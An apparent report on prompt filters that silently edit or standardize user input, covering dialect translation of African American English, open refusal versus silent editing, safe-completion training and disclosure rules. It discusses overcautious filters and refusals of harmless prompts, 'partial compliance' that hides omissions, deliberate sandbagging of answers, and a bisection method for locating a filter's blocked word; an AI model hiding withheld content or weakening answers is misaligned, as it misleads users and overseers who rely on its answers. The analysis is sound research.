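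Suppose a parent types "My son be coughing at night. What should I do?" In AAE, "be" in this position marks a repeated action, so the parent means that the boy coughs most nights. A good translation would be "My son often coughs at night." A translator that treated "be" as a mistake for "is" might write "My son is coughing tonight," and the model would then explain how to get through one bad night instead of giving advice about a recurring cough.

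Even an accurate translation can spoil the task if the model is supposed to work on the user's wording. A songwriter might ask for the next line after "He be working while the city sleep." Translated as "He is usually working while the city sleeps", the line keeps its meaning but loses its rhythm, and the model will probably continue in the wrong voice. The same problem affects dialogue for a character and messages to friends.

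If the system doesn't show the translation, it has made a silent edit. The parent could easily correct "tonight" if it appeared above the answer, but otherwise has no reason to suspect a translation error. Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that translating into SAE may reinforce dominant norms at the expense of the dialect, and they call for transparency and user control. Their system also depends on knowing which dialect the user speaks. For AAE, guessing that from someone's writing comes close to guessing their race.

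*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides evidence on how well a current model translates real AAE. The researchers took tweets from accounts that earlier work had identified as African American and had Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into SAE and then back into AAE. The resulting collection, REAL-AAE, contains 17,479 sets.

Three native speakers of AAE reviewed 2,000 of the sets. They judged whether each SAE translation had the same meaning as the tweet, partly the same meaning or a different one. All three chose the same answer 91.3 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't show how many translations were accurate. The reviewers belonged to the research team, and none came from the South.

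A translation can pass this check and still change the tone. Gemini rendered one tweet's promise of "bull ish bull ish n more bull ish" as "nonsense, nonsense, and more nonsense". The meaning is about the same, but few people who had written the first version would accept the second as their own joke.

Converting a query into standard English doesn't guarantee a better result, either. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tested six retrievers (programs that find documents relevant to a question) on 647 health queries in AAE. After GPT-5-mini translated the queries into standard English, three retrievers ranked the right document higher and three showed no change. Five still had a significant gap between dialects, and the sixth had no significant gap before translation. The researchers caution that translation may also add or drop medical content.

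In *ViDia2Std* (2026), researchers used a model to convert Vietnamese dialect into standard Vietnamese before machine-translating it into English. Some of the translations got worse, and the model's conversion mistakes explained only 17.5 percent of those cases. Sometimes the translation system did worse with a correct standard sentence than with the original dialect.

### When the model does the standardizing

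A model can also replace a user's dialect when no filter has changed the prompt, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* mainly studies this behavior. The researchers split each tweet and its SAE translation into a beginning and an ending, then showed six open-weight models one beginning and both endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, a model could choose "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six chose the SAE version.

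The table shows how often each model chose the SAE ending across the collection.

| Model | After an SAE beginning | After an AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 66.3% | 36.6% |

Four models chose SAE more often than AAE even when the user's text was in AAE. Gemma 3 usually matched the user's dialect, and DeepSeek-R1 chose each dialect about half the time in both cases.

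The result depends on where the researchers split the tweets. Under a different split, Phi-4 matched an AAE beginning 60.1 percent of the time instead of 40.1 percent, which would reverse the finding for that model. The researchers explain that the ending in the other dialect comes from a parallel sentence, so a badly aligned split can drop or repeat words where the parts join. A model might then reject that ending for its grammar. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the percentages hard to rely on.

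The researchers therefore put more weight on a score based on probabilities. Let S be the SAE ending and A the AAE ending. For each tweet, the score is

[log P(S | SAE beginning) − log P(A | SAE beginning)] − [log P(A | AAE beginning) − log P(S | AAE beginning)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favors SAE after SAE, and the second measures how strongly it favors AAE after AAE. All six models had positive average scores no matter how the tweets were split, and the researchers interpret this as a preference for SAE.

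But the terms can be rearranged into the total log probability of S after both beginnings, minus the same total for A. If nonstandard spelling is harder for a model to predict, its score will be high even if it adapts well to the user's dialect. Gemma 3 had the highest score, 89.3, although it was the only model that usually chose AAE after AAE. The score shows that AAE is less predictable for the models, which isn't quite the same as showing that they correct it.

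The researchers used this score to find which features of AAE make the models prefer SAE most strongly. For every model, the top category was clause-level grammar, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Habitual "be" belongs to a category with a smaller effect. This ranking may partly reflect how unusual the other wording was in each group of tweets.

Training may contribute to the preference. Developers use reward models to score possible answers while training a chatbot, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that these models are biased against AAE and toward standard English.

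When the model itself switches to Standard American English while finishing someone's text message, the change is harder to disclose than a filter's edit because there is no edited prompt to show. An operator that translates prompts, by contrast, can save both versions and show them to the user.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

The same study tests a remedy called activation steering, which leaves the prompt exactly as the user typed it. At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers represents the text. The researchers compared these numbers for 7,000 AAE texts and their SAE translations, and averaged the differences to get a direction, v, that points from SAE toward AAE. While the model runs, the program adjusts the numbers h at four layers:

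h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength and w gives more weight to the layers with the most influence on dialect. To find those layers, the researchers scrambled the AAE features in the input, then restored the model's original activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this moved the model furthest back toward AAE.

On 2,000 new pairs, steering raised the share of AAE endings chosen after AAE beginnings by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Retraining a small part of each model raised it by 6 to 12 points, and adding examples to the prompt raised it by 5 to 10. Steering barely affected the choices after SAE beginnings, and scores on general knowledge and math tests changed by at most 2.5 points.

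Even so, the steered models matched AAE only 50 to 66 percent of the time. It is also unclear why Gemma 3, without steering, matched AAE 63 percent of the time in the earlier test but only 43 percent in this one, which used a selection of tweets from the same collection. That difference is too large to be chance, and steering only brought Gemma 3 back up to 61 percent. The gains from steering are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, since the researchers scored every method on the same pairs.

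Three native speakers on the research team also compared 200 pairs of the models' continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73 percent of pairs and the ordinary version a better match in 10 percent. They found the AAE exaggerated or forced in 5 percent of the steered versions and 35 percent of the ordinary ones.

Steering a model requires access to its internal numbers, which companies selling closed models rarely provide. Steering also makes the model write more AAE, and not every AAE speaker wants that.

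### What AAE speakers want

For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Several said autocorrect changed their meaning, and one said that with slang "it will just change everything". Red lines under their names and ordinary expressions made some feel that the software had not been built for them, and another participant said that language the software doesn't understand is not necessarily wrong.

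Many of the same people valued help sounding professional in emails or job applications. One said her parents, who aren't native English speakers, use the underlined suggestions to decide whether to correct a message. A suggestion leaves that decision to the writer, whereas autocorrect makes the change first and the writer has to notice and undo it.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations. For each, participants could choose standard English, AAE, automatic detection of their dialect, a setting they could control themselves, or no preference. Most answers favored standard English or a setting they controlled. Participants leaned toward standard English when software was completing an email and were more open to automatic detection when it was completing a text message.

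A larger experiment suggests that many AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to imitate them. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers to answer difficult questions about short videos, with suggestions from one assistant that used AAE and another that used SAE. The roughly 400 who recognized the difference trusted the SAE assistant more on average and relied on it more often, though the effects were small (0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations). Some participants found the AAE assistant fun or relatable, while others thought it was mocking Black culture. The suggestions were prewritten, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react in a real conversation.

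The amount of dialect also matters. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), people found chatbots that used heavy AAE more offensive than those that used less, and rated them lower on every measure. The researchers suspect that exaggerated phonetic spellings were the cause.

These studies asked people about the language AI produces or the corrections it makes to their writing, not about translating their prompts before the model reads them. Someone can prefer answers in SAE and still expect the model to understand a question as they wrote it. *Rejected Dialects* also warns against assuming that all AAE speakers have the same preferences.

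### Choosing by task

Converting dialect into standard English is most useful when the user wants information and the exact wording doesn't matter. To find a passage in a privacy policy, a system can search with both the original question and a translation, then answer the original question. A bad translation would then make one search useless, but the system would still answer what the user asked. For a health question, the system should also show the user its interpretation, such as "Your son coughs most nights", because a small error could change the advice.

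When someone asks for help with a formal email, converting it to standard English may be the whole point, and the user can see the result and reject it before sending. For lyrics, dialogue and personal messages, the system should leave the user's words alone unless asked to translate them. The same applies to quoted speech, because a witness statement or an interview loses its value as a record if software rewrites it.

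Consent to translation has to apply to the task rather than to the person, because the same user may want SAE in an email and AAE in a text ten minutes later. Consent doesn't make a translation accurate, so a parent who has turned translation on still needs to see the word "tonight" to correct it. And if a service works well only when translation is on, AAE speakers have little choice about accepting it.

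## Is it better to refuse openly or to edit silently?

When a filter wrongly flags a harmless prompt, an open refusal usually serves the user better than a silent edit. The exceptions are edits that almost never change the answer and requests where a wrong answer would do little harm. Operators can also take a middle course by showing the user the edit, asking before making it, or answering part of the request and saying what they left out.

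Researchers have studied how people react to refusals, vague answers and deleted posts, but not how they react when a safety filter silently edits a prompt. Part of the comparison therefore has to rest on argument and illustrative numbers.

### The case for editing silently

A silent edit gets the user an answer. If someone types "Why does the damn boiler keep cutting out?", a filter can drop "damn" without changing what they're asking. A refusal would make them retype the question just to remove that word.

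Rewording a question is harder for some people than for others. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) argues for having a model rewrite prompts for users who struggle to express what they need. Most commercial chatbot users have no special skill in writing prompts, and the paper cites evidence that bad responses disproportionately affect those with less education or less fluent English. A refusal leaves these users to guess which word caused it and find another way to ask.

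Editing helps these users when the edit is right, but they may also have the most trouble spotting a wrong answer. If a filter cuts "rape" from a request for rape counseling, a fluent reader may wonder why the answer lists only general therapists, while a reader with limited English may assume that the town has no rape counselors.

Editing silently also avoids accusing the user of wrongdoing. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models phrase refusals, 72 percent of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Someone asking how to respond to a coworker's insult could get the same refusal as someone asking for help writing an insult.

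That is a fault in the wording, which an operator can fix without hiding anything. A refusal could read, "Our filter stopped this message because of one word, and it may be wrong." *You Shouldn't Have Asked* also reports that newer models already vary their refusals more and give reasons. A silent edit spares people's feelings only until they find out. A user who learns that a service has been deleting "gay" from their questions may well feel more insulted than one who got a clumsy refusal.

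Forum moderators face a similar choice. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among people who run forums on the Discourse software, one moderator described routinely editing bad language and personal attacks out of members' posts. Some members complained and wanted to make the changes themselves. The moderator thought waiting for them was impractical, because the target might read the attack in the meantime and the team had no time to follow up with every author. The moderator thought public notices were no better, because they could shame someone over an honest mistake.

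None of these reasons applies to a chatbot. Nobody else is waiting to read the prompt, software can write the notice, and only the user sees it.

Editing has a stronger advantage when the goal is privacy. If a user pastes in a working access key, refusing the request and masking the key both keep it from the model, but only masking also gets the user an answer. Masking protects the key just as well when the user is told about it, and a user who knows the text contained a key can remove it before pasting the same text into another tool.

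Editing also leaves a readable record. *Boogu-Image-0.1* recommends sanitizing unsafe requests while rewriting them, as an "interpretable first line of content moderation". A rewritten prompt is easier to interpret than a risk score, but users can't read it if the operator keeps it private.

The strongest argument for silent editing is that it helps keep the rules secret. An abuser who gets a refusal knows the attempt failed, and can work out why from repeated refusals. For example, if a prompt has 64 words and exactly one is on a word list, the abuser can send half of the prompt, learn from the response which half contains the listed word, and split that half again. Six rounds are enough to find the word. If the system edits silently, the abuser has to look for the effect of the edit by comparing answers that also vary by chance.

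Still, abusers know what they asked for and can see when they didn't get it. They can run a prompt 50 times or try disguised spellings, much as an outside auditor would. Ordinary users have no reason to run such tests, so secrecy hides the edits better from them than from the abusers the filter was meant to stop.

An operator can slow the search by limiting how many flagged prompts an account may send per hour. Secrecy also matters more for some rules than others. Hiding how a filter detects malware may protect someone, but abusers gain little from learning that the filter reacts to a familiar slur.

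### Do explanations help people evade the rules?

Evidence on this question comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate each community. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed 32 million posts and found that people who received explanations from moderators were less likely to have later posts removed. They may have learned the rules, or learned to break them without getting caught.

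Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, point out that this question is still open. They examined about 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, and estimated how likely each person was to respond in one of three ways. Self-censorship meant a sharp drop in posting, and resistance meant an unusually high rate of further removals. They defined compliance as the absence of both:

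P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

By this definition, a person who learns to evade the filter counts as compliant, so the study can't settle the question either. It does suggest that the best explanation depends on the offense. Detailed explanations were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire for serious violations. Only 33 of the 480 effects of this kind that the researchers tested remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

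People who received messages from bots complied more and censored themselves less than people who received messages from human moderators. Bots may handle simpler violations, which could explain part of the difference. Everyone in the analysis had received some explanation, so it doesn't compare explaining a removal with leaving it unexplained.

These findings weakly support explaining routine flags in full and giving less detail about serious ones. They concern public posts on Reddit, where people want an audience. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with something harmful may have a stronger incentive to use an explanation to get around the filter.

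### The case for refusing openly

After an open refusal, the user can reword the question, complain or try another service, but each of these remedies has limits.

Rewording works when people can see how their words affect the result. In the DALL-E 3 experiment, Jahani and colleagues found that participants whose prompts mostly reached the new model unedited wrote prompts 24 percent longer than participants using the older model did. The gap widened as participants made more attempts, and people at every skill level improved by adapting. Users learn less from an unexplained refusal than from a picture, because they can tell that something in the prompt was wrong but not what. Naming the flagged word would help them, but it would also help abusers.

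Rewording also takes effort, and more from some people than from others. One participant in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a survey of Reddit users, explained that she is autistic and that writing in a way others will receive well takes her significant effort. She felt that her effort on a post that was removed had been for nothing. If a filter flags a dialect more often, its speakers would also have to reword their questions more often, perhaps in standard English each time. An open refusal reveals this unequal treatment to the user but doesn't reduce it.

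A refusal can burden the user more in a long conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues that researchers should study refusals in mental health support as experiences that unfold over an interaction rather than as isolated replies. Someone who has spent ten messages working up to a disclosure may not try again after a refusal.

Complaints can help everyone else, because the operator can learn from them where the filter goes wrong. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes users' trust. They described users who don't realize that moderation has happened, and one said moderation can't be called successful "when most users have no knowledge of it". The paper also says that secrecy keeps experts and the public from giving feedback that could improve a platform's rules.

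Instead of waiting for complaints, however, an operator could have staff compare 200 original prompts a week with their edited versions. Staff would soon notice a filter that deletes "gay" from history questions. Other errors would be harder to judge, because staff may not know why a user mentioned an age or an illness. An operator that hears no complaints also has little incentive to make this comparison.

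Refusing openly doesn't guarantee useful feedback either. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* described TikTok notices that cite a violation of the community guidelines without identifying the rule. Users can press a button to appeal, but they don't know what happens after that. A chatbot that refused this way would show users the error but give them no way to get it fixed.

Users can switch to another assistant only if one is available. A student may have access to just one approved chatbot at school, and a bank's customers have to use the bank's own assistant. Even so, a student who is refused knows to ask a teacher, while a student whose request was silently edited may hand in an essay on the wrong subject.

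### What people prefer

Studies of refusals consistently find that people dislike short, unexplained ones. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of denying a request in two studies, one about technical limits and the other about restrictions based on social policy. Participants rated brief denials with no reason as more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews this and other user research and also concludes that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives.

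In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of replies. In their study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. The researchers gave each participant a question and a motive to imagine. For example, a participant might imagine asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone, either to rescue a relative's family photos or to expose someone else's private conversations.

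For half of the participants, the chatbot fully answered the questions with harmless motives and did not fully answer those with harmful motives. For the other half, it did the reverse. This let the researchers separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the motive.

The four ways of holding back were a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a related topic, and "partial compliance", which meant giving general information without usable details or any notice that something was missing. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each style's average rating differed from that of a full answer.

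| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Participants liked partial compliance best by a wide margin. They also rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with reasons, although it was the only style designed to conceal that the chatbot was withholding something. Zheng and colleagues describe it as "creating an illusion of compliance".

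This is the closest these studies come to a silent edit, because the user gets a smooth answer with no notice that something was left out. The result suggests that operators shouldn't use satisfaction ratings to decide whether silent editing is acceptable. People can't mark down an answer for an omission they don't notice, so an operator who tests designs by user preference could choose the one that hides the most.

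Many participants probably sensed that partial compliance gave them a thin answer. They rated it 1.34 points lower than a full answer on how far the chatbot had done what they asked, compared with 4.18 points lower for a direct refusal. A silent edit can be harder to detect, because the answer may be detailed and confident but address a different question.

The motive participants imagined had little effect on their ratings overall. For questions with harmless motives, which a filter should have passed, participants rated their satisfaction with partial compliance about 1.6 points higher than with an explained refusal. But they didn't have to use the answers, so someone pretending to rescue family photos lost nothing if the advice was too vague to work. The experiment also covered only single exchanges, so participants couldn't ask a follow-up question and discover what the answer had left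 out.

The Reddit survey by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues gives a better idea of how often people overlook a hidden decision in practice. Neither Reddit nor most of its communities automatically tell people when a moderator removes their post, and they can still see it on their own profile page. The researchers used a program to pick random recent posts, waited at least three hours, and surveyed people whose posts moderators had removed. They received 907 usable responses.

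Of these 907 people, 41.8 percent hadn't noticed the removal until the invitation arrived. In written comments, 37 percent said they didn't understand why it had happened. People who had noticed the removal, or who had received an explanation, were more likely to consider it fair. Those who had received no notice sometimes invented theories about how moderation worked, which reinforced their negative attitudes.

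These are associations, so they don't prove that notices make people feel fairly treated. Moderators might explain themselves more often when the violation is obvious. Only about 8 percent of those invited took part, and some who hadn't noticed might have noticed a day later. But a Reddit user can check whether a post still appears in the community, while someone whose prompt has changed usually has nothing to check, so the share of people who miss a silent edit could be well above 42 percent.

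In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver concludes that platforms should notify people, explain the decision clearly and respond properly to appeals. He also questions whether it is fair to expect volunteer moderators to do all this. A company that filters prompts can automate the notice and the explanation, but it would still need staff for appeals. In the survey, whether people thought a bot or a person had written the explanation made no measurable difference to perceived fairness.

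None of these studies edited anyone's prompt. The DALL-E 3 experiment did edit prompts, but it compared rewriting them with leaving them mostly alone, not with refusing them.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

A simple calculation shows when a silent edit would be better for a user whose harmless prompt has triggered the filter. Let r be the user's loss from an open refusal, including the time spent rewording the question. Let d be the chance that a silent edit materially changes the answer. If the answer doesn't materially change, the user loses nothing.

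If it does, let u be the chance that the user fails to notice, and h the harm that follows. A user who does notice is in roughly the same position as someone who got a refusal, so the cost is r again. The average cost of a silent edit is

d[uh + (1 − u)r]

Suppose that r = 1, h = 10, u = 0.8 and d = 0.3. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a real service. The edit then costs 0.3 × (8 + 0.2), or 2.46, about two and a half times as much as a refusal. The two costs are equal when

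d = r / [uh + (1 − u)r]

which in this example is 1/8.2, or about 0.12. A silent edit is the better choice only if it materially changes fewer than about 12 percent of the answers.

The next table applies these costs to 1,000 harmless prompts in each of two varieties of English, using the false positive rates that Kim and colleagues measured for the image-prompt filter NSFW-T. The filter wrongly flagged 15.58 percent of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 43.75 percent in Chicano English. Kim and colleagues measured only how often the filter flagged prompts, and the costs are still illustrative.

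| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged | Total cost of refusing | Total cost of silent editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 156 | 156 | 383 |
| Chicano English | 438 | 438 | 1,076 |

Under both policies, Chicano English speakers lose 2.8 times as much as the other group because the filter flags their prompts 2.8 times as often. Silent editing widens the gap between the groups from 282 to 693 units, but it would narrow the gap if d were small enough. For example, if edits changed only 5 percent of answers, each edit would cause a loss of 0.41 units, and the gap would be about 116 units.

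The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Cost of a silent edit | Editing is better if it changes fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.46 | 12% of answers |
| 42% of users fail to notice, as on Reddit | 1.43 | 21% of answers |
| An unnoticed change is only twice as bad as a refusal | 0.54 | 56% of answers |
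| An unnoticed change is 50 times as bad as a refusal | 12.06 | 2.5% of answers |

The third row might describe a request for a birthday poem, where a slightly wrong one wastes little more time than a refusal would. The last row might describe a question about a drug dose. An operator that serves both would need a different policy for each.

A refusal can also do serious harm. If someone in distress is likely to give up after a refusal, r might be 5 instead of 1. A silent edit, with a loss of 2.7, would then be the better choice. But a wrong answer could also do more harm to someone in distress. If h rose from 10 to 50, the loss from the edit would be 12.3, and refusing would be better again. Neither option is good enough for this user, so the operator should look for a third.

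The chance that a deletion changes the answer also depends on the word. It is near zero for "damn" in the boiler question and near one for "gay" in a question about gay bars. An average of 10 percent could combine thousands of trivial deletions of swear words with a smaller number of edits that nearly always ruin the request. Most of the harm would then fall on people who rely on identity terms. An operator could delete swear words but leave identity terms in place, and refuse openly if the filter still flags the sentence.

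This calculation leaves out harmful prompts, so it excludes silent editing's benefit of keeping the rules secret from abusers. It also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for users' complaints about refusals, which may lead the operator to fix the filter and lower later false positive rates. Silent editing gives up that benefit.

### Showing the edit, with a way back

The simplest alternative is to show the user what changed. A service could write above the answer, "We removed the word 'gay' and answered this question: Write a short history of bars in Chicago." The user would then see why the answer is useless. The notice would also embarrass the operator, which might get the rule changed quickly.

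In the example above, if the notice reduced the share of users who miss a changed answer from 80 to 20 percent, the loss from an edit would fall from 2.46 to 0.84, slightly less than the loss from a refusal. If more than about 26 percent of users overlooked the notice, refusing would be better. So the design of the notice matters a great deal, and a small icon that opens a list of changes might not be enough.

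A service could instead ask for confirmation and wait: "Our filter won't pass on one word in this message. Shall we send it without that word?" The user then sees the change before they can act on the changed answer. But this interrupts everyone whose prompt the filter flags, including the person with the boiler. Someone whose harmless prompts trigger the filter 44 percent of the time would see the question almost every other message, and people who are interrupted often may start to agree without reading. Confirmation suits filters that rarely make mistakes and requests where a mistake would be serious.

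When search engines suspect a spelling mistake, they show results for the corrected spelling right away, along with a link to search for the original. A chatbot could do the same by answering the edited prompt and offering a button labeled "Answer my original question". A user who spots an error could then undo it with one click. If that click counts as a loss of 0.1, and 20 percent of users still miss the change, the average loss from an edit falls to 0.62.

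The button works only if the operator is willing to send the original prompt to the model. That is reasonable for a dialect translation or a mild swear word, where the edit was more of a guess than a rule. Sending the original makes no sense for a request the operator has decided to block, because an abuser can press the button too. Anthropic's visible model switching partly solves this problem, since a user of Opus 5 can choose to send a flagged message unchanged to a less capable model.

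All three designs require the system to keep the original prompt at least until the user has responded. They also need readable edits, which methods such as PromptSan-Modify don't produce.

### Answering the safe part

A model can also read the whole prompt and decide how much of it to answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on whether they judged the request acceptable, whereas safe-completion training evaluates the model's answer.

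Under the older approach, small differences in wording could determine whether a model answered. Researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about setting off a material used in fireworks. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but replied only that it couldn't help when they asked for the same information in a slightly more suspicious way.

GPT-5 gave a more useful reply to the first version. It said it couldn't provide the electrical specifications or calculate the chance of a misfire, and explained why. It then pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A professional running a licensed display would know what was missing and where to find it.

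In training, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a polite refusal with a reason and alternatives. It then practices, and other models score each answer for helpfulness and safety on scales from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an example with invented scores, a full but dangerous answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. An unexplained refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that covers the safe part might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can. Clear alternatives and well-reasoned refusals also raise the helpfulness score.

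The researchers tested the result on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behavior, some harmful and some not. Three to five people independently compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them. One comparison was between two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The other was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways.

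| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completion training | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair gives the fairer comparison, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. The researchers also used a model to grade answers to about 9,000 prompts. Unlike the human reviewers, the model was instructed to give unexplained refusals the lowest possible score for helpfulness, so part of the improvement on that test comes from the scoring rule.

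This approach avoids the distortion of editing a prompt because the model works from the user's own words, but the user may still not know what is missing. The training examples call for a reason for a refusal, but they describe the middle kind of response only as general guidance within safety limits. A model could meet that description with a vague answer that never mentions the omission, which would amount to the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. The published ratings cover safety, helpfulness and the balance between them, so they don't show how often the model told users what it had left out.

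*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more explicit approach. It keeps the refusal and steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes clear to the user what the model won't do, though it may be more than a harmless request needs. Developers could combine the strengths of both approaches by rewarding answers for helping with the safe part and for stating in a sentence what they don't cover.

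If a separate filter deletes words before the model reads the prompt, the model can't assess the full request or explain what is missing. An operator that wants partial answers would have to pass the original prompt to the model, perhaps with a note that the filter flagged it, and check the answer afterward.

### Masking that software can undo

This doesn't work for private data, since the purpose of sanitizing it is to keep the original from the model. Software can instead replace each private detail with a numbered tag and keep a list that matches tags to details. "Ask Maria Ortiz to send Tom Reed the lease" becomes "Ask [PERSON_1] to send [PERSON_2] the lease". The model drafts the message with the tags, and the software puts the names back before the user reads it.

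The numbers let the model tell who does what. If both names became [NAME], it might address the message to the wrong person. The software also has to use the same tag each time a person appears, even when the user writes "Maria" in one sentence and "Ms. Ortiz" in the next. The list holds all the private details in one place, so the operator should protect it and delete it when the conversation ends.

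A short notice, such as "The model will not see these names", would make the masking visible to the user with almost no downside. The user could then also catch mistakes, such as the filter masking Ada Lovelace's name in a history question.

Restoring a detail afterward can't correct advice that depended on it. If someone asks when to start drawing a pension, the answer depends on their age, so the software should ask whether it may send their real age.

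## What do developers' own rules and the law require them to disclose?

In their published rules, OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to be honest about declining a request, but those rules don't govern a filter that edits the prompt before it reaches the model. EU and US law contain several duties that might cover a silent edit, though legislators wrote none of them with prompt editing in mind. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a silently edited prompt, so lawyers have to argue from the wording of statutes and from cases about other products.

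### Rules for the model

*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. According to passages quoted by AI commentator Mowshowitz in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means giving a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude "does not need to share its reasons" for declining a request, but it should be open about not helping.

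Under these rules, Claude may refuse without explanation but may not give a vague answer that hides an omission. Participants in an experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred such vague answers to unexplained refusals.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions as well as specific instructions. The new text also limits how far a model may depart from what the user asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually choose as the user's actual choice.

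In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also instructed the model to say explicitly when it can't follow an instruction, and then to follow the remaining ones or refuse. OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Neither company promises that its models always behave this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and promises to report the differences in its system cards.

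### The filter in front of the model

If a filter deletes "gay" from the request for a history of gay bars, the model answers the remaining words fully and honestly, and the user gets an essay on the wrong subject. The model has still followed both companies' rules, because it hasn't declined anything or weakened its answer.

The gap exists because these documents govern how models behave, and a separate filter isn't part of the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The model can disclose an edit only if it can detect one, such as when the filter leaves a tag like [FILTERED] or the operator adds a note. Even then, the operator might instruct the model to keep the note confidential.

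OpenAI also committed itself, in the October 2025 Spec, to further transparency when it adapts ChatGPT's behavior "in significant ways", such as through system messages or because of local laws. That promise is among the Spec's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the current version. A user could argue that deleting words from prompts significantly changes ChatGPT's behavior. OpenAI could answer that the model behaves as before and only its input has changed.

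The promise covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encouraged but didn't require developers who build on its models to follow the same principles. It said it gave developers wide latitude partly because overly restrictive products would lose out in an open market. But users don't know which products make silent edits, so competition can't discourage them.

The October 2025 Spec also mentions a change to the model's input made for technical reasons. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software keeps the newest and most relevant text and drops the rest, and the user "may not be aware of this truncation". If the user gave an important detail early in the conversation, the answer could ignore it, as could happen after a silent edit.

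Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to disguise weakened answers, but that rule does little to constrain the company. Five months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction designed to weaken some answers without telling the user.

Other companies' published rules have similar limits. Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app list kinds of output the app should avoid, but don't commit Google to showing users how software has changed their prompts. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to Constantin. Microsoft had described DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting in its developer manual, which informed the businesses buying the service but not necessarily the people using their products.

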